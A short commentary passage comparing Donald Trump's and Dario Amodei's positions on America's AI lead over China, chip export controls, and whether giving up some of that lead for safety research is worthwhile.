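Trump and Amodei are closer on China than the September exchange suggested. Amodei wants to keep the American lead and supports tighter chip controls than Trump does. As Mowshowitz notes, Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for the United States to give up some of it for safety. He also thinks export controls can slow China in the meantime. Trump also says the United States is leading by a lot, but he treats giving up any of that lead as a loss. Whether giving up a few months of it would improve safety much depends on how quickly alignment research can produce results,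 which no survey of researchers has covered.
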